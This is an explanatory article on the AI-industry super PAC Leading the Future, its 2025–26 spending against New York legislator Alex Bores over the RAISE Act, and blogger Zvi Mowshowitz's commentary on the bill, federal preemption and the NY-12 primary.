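# Zvi Mowshowitz on the Leading the Future super PAC and its campaign against Alex Bores

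## The writer, the super PAC and the New York bill

Leading the Future (LTF) is an American political group that investors and executives in the artificial intelligence industry launched in August 2025. They gave it more than $100 million to help candidates who favour light regulation of AI and to defeat those who favour stricter regulation. In November 2025 it named Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had sponsored an AI safety bill called the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was one of the group's critics.

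Mowshowitz used to be a trader and a professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering. His blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, has dealt mainly with AI since 2023. He thinks there is a serious chance that advanced AI will kill everyone, and he favoured the RAISE Act and opposed LTF. Each week he publishes a numbered round-up, usually many thousands of words long, in which he quotes articles, papers and posts on X and comments on each. A recurring section, "The Quest for Sane Regulations", follows legislation and lobbying. Anyone judging his comments later is reading reactions that he often wrote within days of the news.

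### Super PACs and the Fairshake method

A political action committee, or PAC, raises money to influence elections, and an ordinary one may give some of it to candidates. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited amounts for or against candidates, but it may not donate to them or coordinate with their campaigns, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025). In practice, super PACs mostly buy advertising.

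LTF's founders could copy the recent success of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake and its affiliates spent well over $100 million on the 2024 elections, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was among its largest donors. Some of the money went into primaries, where fewer people vote and a few million dollars of advertising has more effect. Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, which she lost, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*. Its advertisements often did not mention cryptocurrency. The ones about Porter attacked her honesty and her donors, so voters had no particular reason to think of crypto regulation, though other politicians knew who had paid for the advertisements and why.

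It is hard to say how many votes this money changed. Quiroz-Gutierrez credits Fairshake only with "a role" in the defeat of Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator and crypto sceptic. That caution is sensible, since Donald Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points on the same day. But the threat of such spending can influence politicians even if its effect on votes is uncertain.

A state legislator who sponsors an AI bill gains few votes by it, because few constituents choose a candidate on that issue. If sponsoring the bill brings even a one-in-twenty chance of facing several million dollars of hostile advertising in the next primary, the safer choice is to leave it to somebody else. Nobody then spends money against the legislator, so no campaign finance filing records the effect. A group with enough money for a dozen hard campaigns can in this way influence hundreds of politicians it never targets.

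For that to happen, though, politicians have to believe the threat and know what provokes it. A group therefore has a reason to announce its target and the offence in advance, and its credibility depends heavily on whether the target then loses. *The AI midterms have already begun*, an October 2025 issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, predicted that the new industry super PACs would go after Bores and Scott Wiener, a California state senator with a similar record. It said that beating them would send the message that "supporting AI safety legislation is a death sentence".

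The method can also anger donors. Ron Conway, a Silicon Valley investor and Democratic donor, had given Fairshake $500,000. According to *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025), he broke with the group in 2024 after it bought $12 million of advertisements for Brown's Republican challenger shortly before Conway was due to meet the Democratic Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, about legislation the industry wanted. A year later Conway was helping to fund LTF.

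### The launch of Leading the Future

LTF announced its launch in a press release on 25 August 2025, with more than $100 million in contributions, according to CryptoSlate's *AI coalition launches $100M SuperPAC to shape US tech policy*. The named backers were Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, Conway, the investor Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity.

Brockman is the president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The Brockmans gave to LTF personally, and SiliconANGLE's list of backers does not include OpenAI, so it is not quite right to call LTF OpenAI's super PAC, as people often do. The summary above Moore's article attributes the money to "heavy hitters like Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI", while the article itself names Brockman. Still, OpenAI had some connection to the project through its chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane. Before the launch, he held talks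 with Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, and he also advised Brockman on his political spending.

Two political consultants run the group, one from each party. Zac Moffatt heads Targeted Victory, a conservative firm that works for the Republican National Committee. Josh Vlasto once worked for Schumer and for Andrew Cuomo, the former governor of New York. He was also a spokesman for Fairshake, so the resemblance between the two groups is not a coincidence. LTF also adopted Fairshake's structure, which combines federal and state super PACs with 501(c)(4) organisations. The latter are non-profits that can campaign on issues and generally don't have to disclose their donors. In congressional primaries LTF works through two affiliated super PACs, American Mission on the Republican side and Think Big on the Democratic side. Moore reports that it also planned to publish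 scorecards on candidates.

LTF promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority" or delay AI's benefits, along with the politicians who support them. It also said it favoured "sensible guardrails". Moffatt and Vlasto described a "vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation", meaning different rules in each state.

The complaint about a patchwork followed a failed attempt at preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. Earlier in 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the House of Representatives put into its version of a large budget bill. The Senate removed the moratorium after opposition from both parties, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes. States remained free to legislate, and LTF said it would begin work in New York,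 California, Illinois and Ohio. The New York legislature had already passed a bill, which was waiting for the governor.

### The RAISE Act in June 2025

Bores and Andrew Gounardes, a state senator from Brooklyn, introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in March 2025. Both houses passed it on 12 June, according to the legislative record at Open States. Its sponsors presented it as modest. Gounardes (2025) pointed out in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* that many large AI companies had already promised to write safety plans, but that no law required them to and a company under competitive pressure could drop the promise.

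The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) begins by limiting who must comply. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. A cheaper model also counts if its developer made it by distillation (training a smaller model with the help of a larger one) and spent over $5 million on the computing. But the duties fall only on a "large developer", one that has trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. A start-up that builds a product on somebody else's model has no duties under the bill, and neither does a university doing academic research.

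The bill addresses "critical harm", which it defines as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. A frontier model must cause or materially enable the harm, either through someone's creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. The bill does not cover biased hiring software or chatbots that give bad advice.

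Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety and security protocol covering its precautions, cybersecurity and testing. It had to publish a redacted copy, send the same copy to the state's attorney general and homeland security division, and let them see a fuller version on request. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and put appropriate safeguards in place. The bill's strictest provision barred a developer from releasing a model at all if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

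After release, the developer had to review the protocol every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, in effect the model itself) or autonomous behavior that no user had asked for counted as an incident if it gave evidence of increased danger. The attorney general could sue for up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for each later one. Private citizens could not sue under the act, and this version did not require outside audits.

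The bill was in this form when LTF chose its target in November. The legislature had passed it, but it was not yet law and did not formally go to Governor Kathy Hochul until 9 December.

### What Hochul changed

Hochul objected that the legislature's text imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that she first proposed replacing the entire text with a near copy of SB 53, the weaker transparency law that California had adopted that September. Legislators won back some of their provisions in negotiations.

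She signed on 19 December 2025, and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) already gave the lower fines that the two sides had agreed. Formally, however, she signed the June text, on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it in the new year. She signed the rewrite on 27 March 2026. The main differences are these:

| | Passed in June 2025 | After the 2026 amendment |
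|---|---|---|
| Who has the full set of duties | Developers with over $100 million in computing costs for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives the reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
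| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The amending bill sets a maximum fine of $1 million, according to the Assembly version published by the New York State Senate. The law firm Morrison Foerster reads the bill the same way in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, although another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, describes penalties "starting at" $1 million. For any company large enough to face the fine, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

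Losing the ban on unsafe releases probably matters more than the smaller fines. Under the amended law, a large developer must publish a plan that describes "in detail" how it handles catastrophic risks, follow the plan, and not mislead the public about it. The act has no separate rule against releasing a model that the company itself has concluded is dangerous. The revenue test also exempts some companies from the heavier duties. City & State mentions well-funded laboratories that sell very little, and foreign developers, including Chinese ones, with lower revenues. These companies must still report incidents if they train a frontier model, but the clause on fines applies only to large developers.

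The amendments also narrowed the rule on reporting stolen weights. Under the June text, a company had to report a theft if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amended definition covers a theft only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and a warning is less useful by then.

Legislators did gain something in the amended law. New York requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and its new office can write further rules. The amended law also sets a lower threshold for catastrophe in one respect, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries instead of 100. Gounardes called it the strongest law in the country, and Bores said they had shown that California's law was a first step and not a ceiling. Both claims are defensible, but the legislature had passed a considerably stronger bill in June.

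### Alex Bores

Bores was an awkward opponent for a group that wanted to portray its critics as enemies of technology. He has a master's degree in computer science from Georgia Tech, specialising in machine learning. From 2014 to 2019 he worked at Palantir, a data analysis company with many government customers, where he started as a data scientist and eventually led work for the federal government. He says he left because Palantir renewed its contract with the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Lonsdale, one of LTF's backers, co-founded Palantir.

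Bores won his Assembly seat, on Manhattan's Upper East Side, in November 2022. In October 2025 he announced that he would run for Congress in New York's 12th district (NY-12), where the long-serving Democrat Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district is safely Democratic, so the party's primary in June 2026 would in effect decide the seat, and Bores faced strong competition from Micah Lasher, Nadler's protégé. Bores had argued in an article for Transformer that Congress should set federal standards for AI, and he was not campaigning for state-by-state regulation as an end in itself.

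Bores's campaign raised $1.2 million on its first day, apparently more than any House candidate had ever raised that quickly. Transformer wrote that people worried about AI might be part of the reason. A post on LessWrong, an internet forum many of them use, had urged readers to donate, and many commenters said they were giving the maximum of about $7,000.

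## What Mowshowitz argued in 2025, and the replies

### The June reading of the bill

Mowshowitz strongly supported the RAISE Act before LTF existed, although he thought it insufficient on its own. Soon after the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, he reviewed it clause by clause in *RTFB* and called it "centrally a transparency bill". He believed the drafters had been "bending over backwards" to spare companies expense, so that even hostile enforcement would cost them little.

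Much of the post concerns who would have to comply with the bill. Mowshowitz cited estimates by the research group Epoch AI and concluded that Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, was probably the only existing model above the bill's computing threshold. He also used OpenAI's o3-pro model to generate a forecast, which was that by 2029 about six American companies would be developing frontier models and about six more would be making expensive distillations of them. He wrote that the bill "would have zero impact on everyone else."

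The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, had called the bill "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups". Mowshowitz replied that none of the 9,000 would have to do anything, and he called the claim "pure bad faith". He was right that the bill would impose no duties on them. A start-up might still suffer if a large developer delayed a model it relied on, but that is a much smaller complaint than eviction. The charge of bad faith is a guess, because trade groups often exaggerate and some of them believe what they say.

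Some critics had also objected that a company dealing with an emergency should not have to report to the state within 72 hours. Mowshowitz pointed out that the bill requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. He wrote a two-sentence sample report.

Mowshowitz's one mistake made the bill look broader than it was. He summarised the definition of critical harm as requiring a weapon of mass destruction, an autonomous act or a crime. Under the clause he had just quoted, an act that doesn't involve such a weapon has to be both autonomous and criminal.

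His treatment of the bill's vaguer standards is less convincing. A developer's safety protocol had to "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm, and the developer could not release a model that created an "unreasonable risk". Mowshowitz answered that of course nobody should release such a model, but a company still would not know how much testing was enough. He himself noted that the attorney general could sue over an inadequate protocol before any harm occurred, and seek an injunction. A court order delaying a major model could cost its developer far more than a $10 million fine, so it is hard to accept that even perverse enforcement would be cheap. Governor Hochul later objected to the bill's lack of specificity too.

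Other critics thought the bill regulated the wrong thing. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, called its goal admirable but disputed its assumption that models are the best place to prevent harm. The Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze* (2025) objected that it put obligations "solely on developers" and ignored everyone else involved in building and using AI. These objections are more serious than the one about start-ups, and they also undercut it, because a bill that burdens only the developers of frontier models can't be driving out thousands of small companies.

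Mowshowitz expected the industry to keep lobbying and to far outspend the bill's supporters. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* later reported that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other New York bills. Mowshowitz also relayed o3-pro's estimate of a 65% chance that the bill would become law as written and a 15% chance that it would do so with negotiated amendments. The bill became law with negotiated amendments.

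### The launch in August

In the week LTF launched, Mowshowitz published his round-up in two parts. *AI #131 Part 1*, on 28 August, covered new products, and *AI #131 Part 2*, the next day, covered policy. In Part 2 he responded to the *Wall Street Journal*'s report of the launch under the heading "The Quest For No Regulations Whatsoever". He was not surprised by the news and hedged little.

He thought the money was for "buying the government, or at least quite a lot of influence on it", and conceded that this was perhaps legal. He relied partly on an anecdote from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. A congressional staffer had told Kokotajlo that Andreessen Horowitz was spending something like $100 million on lobbying, and that this made almost every politician think about how much more they could raise by doing what the firm wanted. "So now we can double that," Mowshowitz wrote.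 One unnamed staffer's impression is weak evidence for a figure of that size, and a super PAC can't give its money to politicians. But his general point doesn't depend on the anecdote, because LTF had openly promised to help its friends and oppose its enemies, and Fairshake had shown that politicians notice when a super PAC does this.

LTF's leaders said they wanted sensible guardrails rather than total deregulation. Mowshowitz asked readers to name any reasonable AI law that "anyone involved has ever said a kind word about". This was a fair test, because LTF could have passed it by endorsing a bill. He also rejected the group's description of its opponents as a "vast force". He said the industry had the money, and the only comparable forces against it were the public's dislike of AI and the physical facts about where AI was heading.

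He was less careful about OpenAI's role. In August he wrote that "OpenAI is helping fund this via Brockman," although the money was the Brockmans' own. In November he described LTF as the super PAC of Andreessen Horowitz and "OpenAI's Chris Lehane". In *AI #145*, on 4 December, he acknowledged that OpenAI "is not itself backing it, but at least Lehane and Brockman are". In the same post he still called it the "OpenAI-a16z-Meta SuperPAC" (a16z is Andreessen Horowitz's nickname), though Meta was not among the backers named at the launch.

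The December wording is the most accurate of the three. Lehane's talks with Andreessen Horowitz before the launch are a better reason to hold OpenAI partly responsible than Brockman's donation, because a company isn't usually held responsible for its president's private donations.

### LTF's case against Bores

LTF's decision to target Bores became public on 17 November 2025. Bores (2026) recalls hearing about it the day before. The group promised to spend "millions" against him and three weeks later raised this to at least $10 million.

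Leading the Future (LTF) said it targeted Bores because he sponsored the RAISE Act, according to a CNBC report relayed by Common Dreams, a left-wing news site. According to Particle News' *AI-Backed Super PAC Targets N.Y. Lawmaker Behind RAISE Act in First Move*, LTF considered the bill ideological and bad for American competitiveness, and wanted a single federal framework. LTF used stronger language in a December advertisement, accusing Bores of "creating a chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* noted that the primary was still many months away and suggested that the advertisement may also have been meant for Governor Hochul, who was then deciding what to do with the bill.

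The advertisement could have made a better argument. Developers generally release the same model nationwide, so if New York forbids a release that California would permit, it may in practice be deciding for Californians as well. The June text of RAISE did contain such a ban. An article in Lawfare (2025) quotes a similar worry from the policy writers Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, that one state's view of the risks "may not be representative of the country as a whole". States may also disagree about what counts as an incident or how soon to report it. Each disagreement adds legal work, which a large company can afford more easily than its smaller rivals can.

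LTF's argument about jobs follows from this. If AI will make the whole economy more productive, a state that delays it causes economic losses, mostly for people who live elsewhere. Moffatt and Vlasto had said in August that their opponents would "prevent the American worker from benefiting" from the country's lead in innovation. They also thought that delay would help China, whose developers would not be held up by New York's attorney general.

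Mowshowitz discussed the attack on Bores in *AI #143*, on 20 November, but did not go through LTF's description of the bill. In June he had put the cost of compliance at "a tiny fraction" of the affected companies' total spending, which is a good answer to LTF's claim about innovation. He didn't calculate the figure, but a written plan and a few short reports cost little compared with a $100 million training run. The only provision that might have held back innovation much was the ban on unsafe releases, and Hochul's amendments removed it.

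Supporters of the bill also pointed to a precedent. Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* compares the bill with New York's 2017 cybersecurity rules for financial companies, which also required written programmes and notice of breaches. Wall Street stayed in New York under those rules, but banks have many other reasons to be there, so the comparison shows only that such rules need not drive companies out.

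In August, Mowshowitz said that worries about Chinese competition had peaked around January and that little had happened since to justify more worry. He was replying to the *Journal*'s remark about the timing of the launch, and his reply doesn't show that the worry is mistaken. He made a better argument in November, in a passage about American and Chinese strategy that did not mention LTF. He wrote that Chinese laboratories were following American ones closely and copying what worked. A country that is following will not necessarily take the lead as soon as the leader slows down.

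That is persuasive up to a point, but a follower can still catch up with a leader that slows down enough. In *AI #146*, on 11 December, he added that the argument had become harder to make now that the Trump administration was letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. LTF had not made that decision, however. For RAISE in particular, the bill's text is enough to answer the argument, because publishing a safety plan would hardly slow an American laboratory down.

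### The push for federal preemption

Mowshowitz accepted more of the case for federal rules than his tone suggests. "Great, we all want a Federal framework," he wrote in *AI #143*, and asked to see one. He also quoted a long post by the policy analyst Samuel Hammond and endorsed nearly all of it. Hammond thought that rules for frontier models should be largely federal, but he doubted that a harmful patchwork existed yet. People often mentioned more than 1,000 state AI bills, but most would never become law. Colorado had passed a broad AI law, but it had not taken effect, and legislators had already revised it to meet the industry's concerns. National companies in almost every industry adapt to different state rules.

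By this time the argument extended beyond New York. The Senate had voted 99–1 in the summer to remove the earlier moratorium on state AI laws, according to *AI #123*. On 20 November congressional Republicans began another attempt to preempt such laws, through the annual defence bill, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025). A draft executive order against state AI laws had leaked in the same week. LTF was spending $10 million on a three-week campaign for preemption.

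Mowshowitz argued that Congress could wait to preempt state AI laws. If those laws began to do real damage, Congress could override them then, knowing which problem it was solving. But a mistake with very advanced AI, he argued, might be impossible to correct. The industry had advised against regulating too early, and he applied the same advice to preemption.

The weak point in Mowshowitz's argument is his assurance that Congress can "always press that button". In the same post, he warned that Congress would find it hugely difficult to update a federal AI law once it had passed one. If so, it might also struggle to protect companies from bad state laws, and the 99–1 vote gave no reason to expect otherwise. Waiting carries that risk, but it may still be the better choice because states can revise their own laws, as Colorado did.

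He was willing to discuss a deal, and could see a case for a two- or three-year moratorium paired with strong federal transparency rules, but not a ten-year one. He mainly feared that a deal would leave all the power with the federal executive, which could ignore the new rules or enforce them selectively against companies it disliked. He also predicted that the AI companies would actually offer "nothing, or damn close to nothing" unless someone forced them to offer more.

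This prediction about the industry's intentions could at least be tested against events. In *The Night Before Preemption*, Leicht was more sympathetic to LTF. He called its talking points "not unreasonable" and noted that it had moved somewhat away from opposing all regulation. But he also noted that it had not proposed any language for the federal framework it wanted. Mowshowitz had asked three months earlier, in August, which AI law these people supported.

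Republican leaders dropped preemption from the defence bill in early December, after opposition that included members of their own party, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #145* that the stock market had barely reacted. He could not tell whether investors had already expected the failure or preemption made little difference to AI companies' value, in which case, he reasoned, the country did not need it.

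Trump signed the executive order on 11 December. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states that had them. A week later, in *AI #147*, Mowshowitz wrote that he mostly expected it "to quietly do nothing", because he thought its legal basis was weak. He also saw no sign that OpenAI or Google had wanted it, although OpenAI had supported the moratorium earlier in the year.

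By then Andreessen Horowitz had published a framework of its own. Mowshowitz gave the firm credit for proposing something concrete, then summarised the offer as "nothing, except also give us money". That was a little unfair, since by his own account the plan required parental consent for users under 13, parental controls and a notice that the user was talking to an AI. But he had a strong case on the dangers that RAISE addressed. The government would measure whether models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, but the plan specified no response to a bad result. Developers would disclose at most such things as a model's release date, languages and terms of service. They would not have to publish a safety plan or report an incident, and states could not require them to.

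The "money" in his summary was public spending on research, training and computing resources, some of which might help the start-ups in the firm's portfolio. Rinehart, who had criticised RAISE in June, assured him that the proposal was in good faith. Mowshowitz replied that, in that case, the firm either thought it fair to offer nothing or did not understand why anyone was worried. The second possibility deserves more weight than he gave it. Somebody who considers an AI catastrophe very unlikely could propose this framework sincerely, though it would still be a poor substitute for RAISE.

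Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed his order. *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026) describes the law she had agreed to as closely aligned with California's. Because the two large states have nearly the same rules, their laws do not create much of a patchwork.

### Whether the attack would backfire

Bores treated the announcement as good news. "It's an honor," he wrote. He told a room of journalists that he appreciated how straightforward LTF was being and simply forwarded its threats to his constituents, according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. He also mentioned his computer science degree, his two patents and his years in the industry. If LTF's backers feared people who understood their business, he said, they were "telling on themselves". He asked for donations from anyone who did not want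 "Trump mega-donors writing all tech policy". The line suited a Manhattan primary, but it was hardly a fair description of Ron Conway, one of LTF's backers.

The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies and so was not a neutral judge, said the same day that the attack had improved Bores's reputation. Like LTF, it also misdescribed RAISE, claiming that the bill would protect people from dangerous chatbots of the kind blamed for young people's deaths, which it did not cover.

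Mowshowitz thought LTF might have made a mistake. He expected it to copy Fairshake and run advertisements about anything except AI. But he quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who suspected that most voters would think better of a candidate the AI industry was spending a fortune to stop. He also quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who argued that Fairshake had succeeded because few people cared about cryptocurrency, whereas many cared about AI. Mowshowitz saw "a huge potential Streisand Effect", in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it. New York City had just elected the left-wing Zohran Mamdani as mayor, and Mowshowitz did not expect its voters to be fond of technology billionaires.

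Mowshowitz called the contest "a reasonably promising fight if Bores has substantial resources", which falls well short of predicting that Bores would win. The condition matters because voters can't learn from an advertisement that never mentions AI who dislikes the candidate or why, so Bores would have to spend money telling them himself. Mowshowitz also pointed out that extra spending on a congressional race stops helping fairly soon, so Bores might not need to match LTF. He thought the crowded field made Piper's point more important. He may be right, since a candidate can win such a race with well under half the vote, but voters who are put off by an attack also have more candidates to turn to.

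Another difficulty was that RAISE did not deal with any of the public complaints about AI that Ó hÉigeartaigh cited, which were suicides, lost jobs, creative rights and chatbots that flirted with children. In a poll that Mowshowitz discussed in *AI #147*, people could choose up to three concerns about AI. Jobs and privacy were the top two, and the three most common answers drew 42%, 35% and 33%. Loss of control was close behind at 32%, but only 22% chose catastrophic misuse. Bores adjusted his message accordingly and talked about children's brains, workers' dignity and energy bills. This was probably sensible campaigning, but he was asking voters to reward him more for opposing the AI industry in general than for the bill that had made him a target.

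Mowshowitz gave his readers little explicit advice, but he called the attack "a highly reasonable pitch for resources" and reproduced Bores's request for contributions, which left little doubt about what he favoured. In *AI #147* he gave Bores only a few lines, recommending his appearance on the Bloomberg podcast *Odd Lots*. "I do appreciate a good Streisand Effect," he wrote. A state legislator would not normally get an hour of national attention for an AI bill, and LTF had helped Bores get it. But most listeners could not vote in NY-12, so the publicity was more likely to bring him donors than votes.

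## The 2026 primary and what it showed

Bores was far from the front of a crowded field when LTF named him as its target in November 2025, according to Weigel's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (2025). He finished second on 23 June 2026, four points behind Micah Lasher. People have since argued about whether LTF's attack cost him the seat or brought him close to winning it.

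### The advertisements and the money

LTF had pledged to spend at least $10 million against Bores and spent about $8 million, through its affiliate Think Big. Mowshowitz had expected the advertisements to be about anything except AI. The one in December attacked Bores's AI bill, but LTF soon turned to his years at Palantir. An early advertisement said that he had worked there while the company had contracts with ICE, and suggested that he was a hypocrite for now wanting to abolish the agency. Bores says he left Palantir over its work for ICE, so he sent LTF a cease-and-desist letter. He found it ironic that a Palantir billionaire was attacking him for having worked at Palantir.

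*Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that LTF's attack advertisements didn't mention AI safety because LTF's position was so unpopular. That overlooks the December advertisement, but it plausibly explains why LTF changed the subject. In a Manhattan Democratic primary, linking Bores to ICE was likely to hurt him more than complaining about state AI rules.

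In February, Jobs and Democracy PAC said it would support Bores. It belongs to Public First, a network of super PACs and advocacy groups that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude and competes with OpenAI, had given $20 million to the network's non-profit, Public First Action. In one advertisement, the PAC said that "right-wing billionaires" were trying to buy the seat and were targeting Bores because he had stood up to them before. The backlash Mowshowitz had hoped for depended on somebody paying to tell voters this.

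The help came late. In April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported that Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent nearly $470,000 on Bores, a small fraction of the eventual total. Guardrails Alliance, another super PAC that supports stricter AI rules, began advertising for him only five days before the vote (Wimbish, 2026, *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC*).

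Published spending totals differ because they include different groups. According to the final filings, Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $13.1 million for Bores and Think Big spent about $8.1 million against him, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counted all the pro-safety groups and found $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him, or about 2.4 to 1.

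Both ratios leave out the $10 million that former mayor Michael Bloomberg put behind Lasher. Adding his money to LTF's brings outside spending to defeat Bores or elect his main rival to about $18 million, almost as much as the $19 million spent to elect Bores. According to Gioino (2026), in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*, all outside spending in the race came to more than $40 million, making it the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

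### Whether the attack helped Bores

In polls from early 2026, both leading candidates still had much support to gain. *Alex Bores New York 12* (Len, 2026) listed three of these polls in March, two of which had sponsors with a stake in the race. The last row of the table gives the Associated Press count with 85% of the vote in, from the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

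| | Sponsor | Bores | Lasher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQR poll | Not stated | 11% | 11% |
| SCR poll | LTF | 11% | 6% |
| PPP poll | A pro-Bores PAC | 20% | 19% |
| Result, 23 June | | 35% | 39% |

Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson, led the first two polls with 23% and came a distant third in the election.

Bores gained a great deal of support after LTF attacked him, but Lasher, whom LTF had not attacked, gained at least as much. Measured from the GQR poll, Bores rose by 24 points and Lasher by 28. Much of this was probably undecided voters settling on the candidates who looked able to win, as happens in any crowded primary. Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI, including endorsements from Nadler, Bloomberg and many of the district's influential Democratic clubs (Nichols, 2026, *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*).

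There is better evidence that LTF changed what the campaign was about. When Eric Neyman urged LessWrong readers to donate to Bores in October 2025, he expected the candidate to say little about AI because few voters cared about it. He wrote in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026) that LTF's announcement changed that. When he conceded, Bores likewise said, "I didn't get in this race to make a point about AI," and blamed powerful people who had wanted to make an example of him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

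The announcement and the advertisements may well have had opposite effects. The announcement brought Bores publicity, donors and eventually $19 million of outside help, while the advertisements gave voters reasons to reject him. The result combines these effects with those of Bloomberg's money and Lasher's endorsements. If the advertisements moved about 2% of voters from Bores to Lasher, they account for the entire margin, but the vote count doesn't show whether they did. It is also impossible to know how Bores would have done if LTF had ignored him, since Public First might then have spent little on him.

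Mowshowitz was much surer. In November he had thought that LTF might have made a mistake. In *AI #174*, published in the week of the vote, he wrote that announcing the target in advance had "definitely net actively helped" Bores, and that LTF had turned him from a long shot into a leading candidate. It would be hard to prove him wrong, but "definitely" is too strong for a race with this much money on both sides. He did agree with Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who was about to join OpenAI, that nobody should conclude that LTF's money was counterproductive in general. He also again attributed the money to "OpenAI and a16z's Leading the Future", although in December he had acknowledged that OpenAI itself was not backing the group.

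### Whether it frightened other politicians

A week before the vote, Bores wrote in *The Nation* that if he lost, "a chilling effect" would reach every statehouse and congressional office, and that if he won, other politicians would see that they could withstand the spending. He lost, so LTF won by the test he had set, though as a candidate asking for support he had reason to overstate the stakes. Adam Kovacevich, who leads the Chamber of Progress, the trade group that had called the RAISE Act an eviction notice, dismissed the other side's explanations. "You only need to spin when you don't succeed," he told Politico.

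Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz had quoted in November, declared LTF a failure the day before the vote. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) argued that Fairshake's method would not work for AI because voters were beginning to care intensely about it. Bores's defeat the next day does not refute her argument, since it concerns the method. But she may have overstated how much voters care. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey in which AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked only 29th out of 39. That may make AI a riskier subject than crypto for a super PAC, but it is hardly enough to decide many elections.

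Politico's reporting after the vote is stronger evidence because it concerns LTF's plans. In *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, a person familiar with the group's strategy said LTF was unlikely to run another negative campaign like the one against Bores. If so, other politicians have less to fear, whatever they think of the result. LTF also did not celebrate in its election-night statement, where it left out Bores's name and referred to "strong and smart guardrails" on AI.

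This was one anonymous source, however, and most of the people who told Politico that the threat had failed were LTF's opponents, who had an interest in saying so. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for regulation, said that politicians no longer seemed particularly afraid. Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First, called the loss "a tactical defeat" and a "strategic victory".

LTF gave its account to Janssen (2026), in *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, on the day of the vote. A spokesperson blamed "Anthropic and its allies" for starting the spending war, put their support for Bores at $21 million through five super PACs, and said LTF was proud to stand against it. The spokesperson added that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong". The chronology of this race contradicts LTF's account of who started the spending, because LTF promised to spend millions three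 months before Jobs and Democracy PAC announced its support for Bores. Kovacevich makes a better version of the argument, that LTF itself was a response to Anthropic's earlier support for state AI laws, though supporting a bill is different from spending millions to end its sponsor's career.

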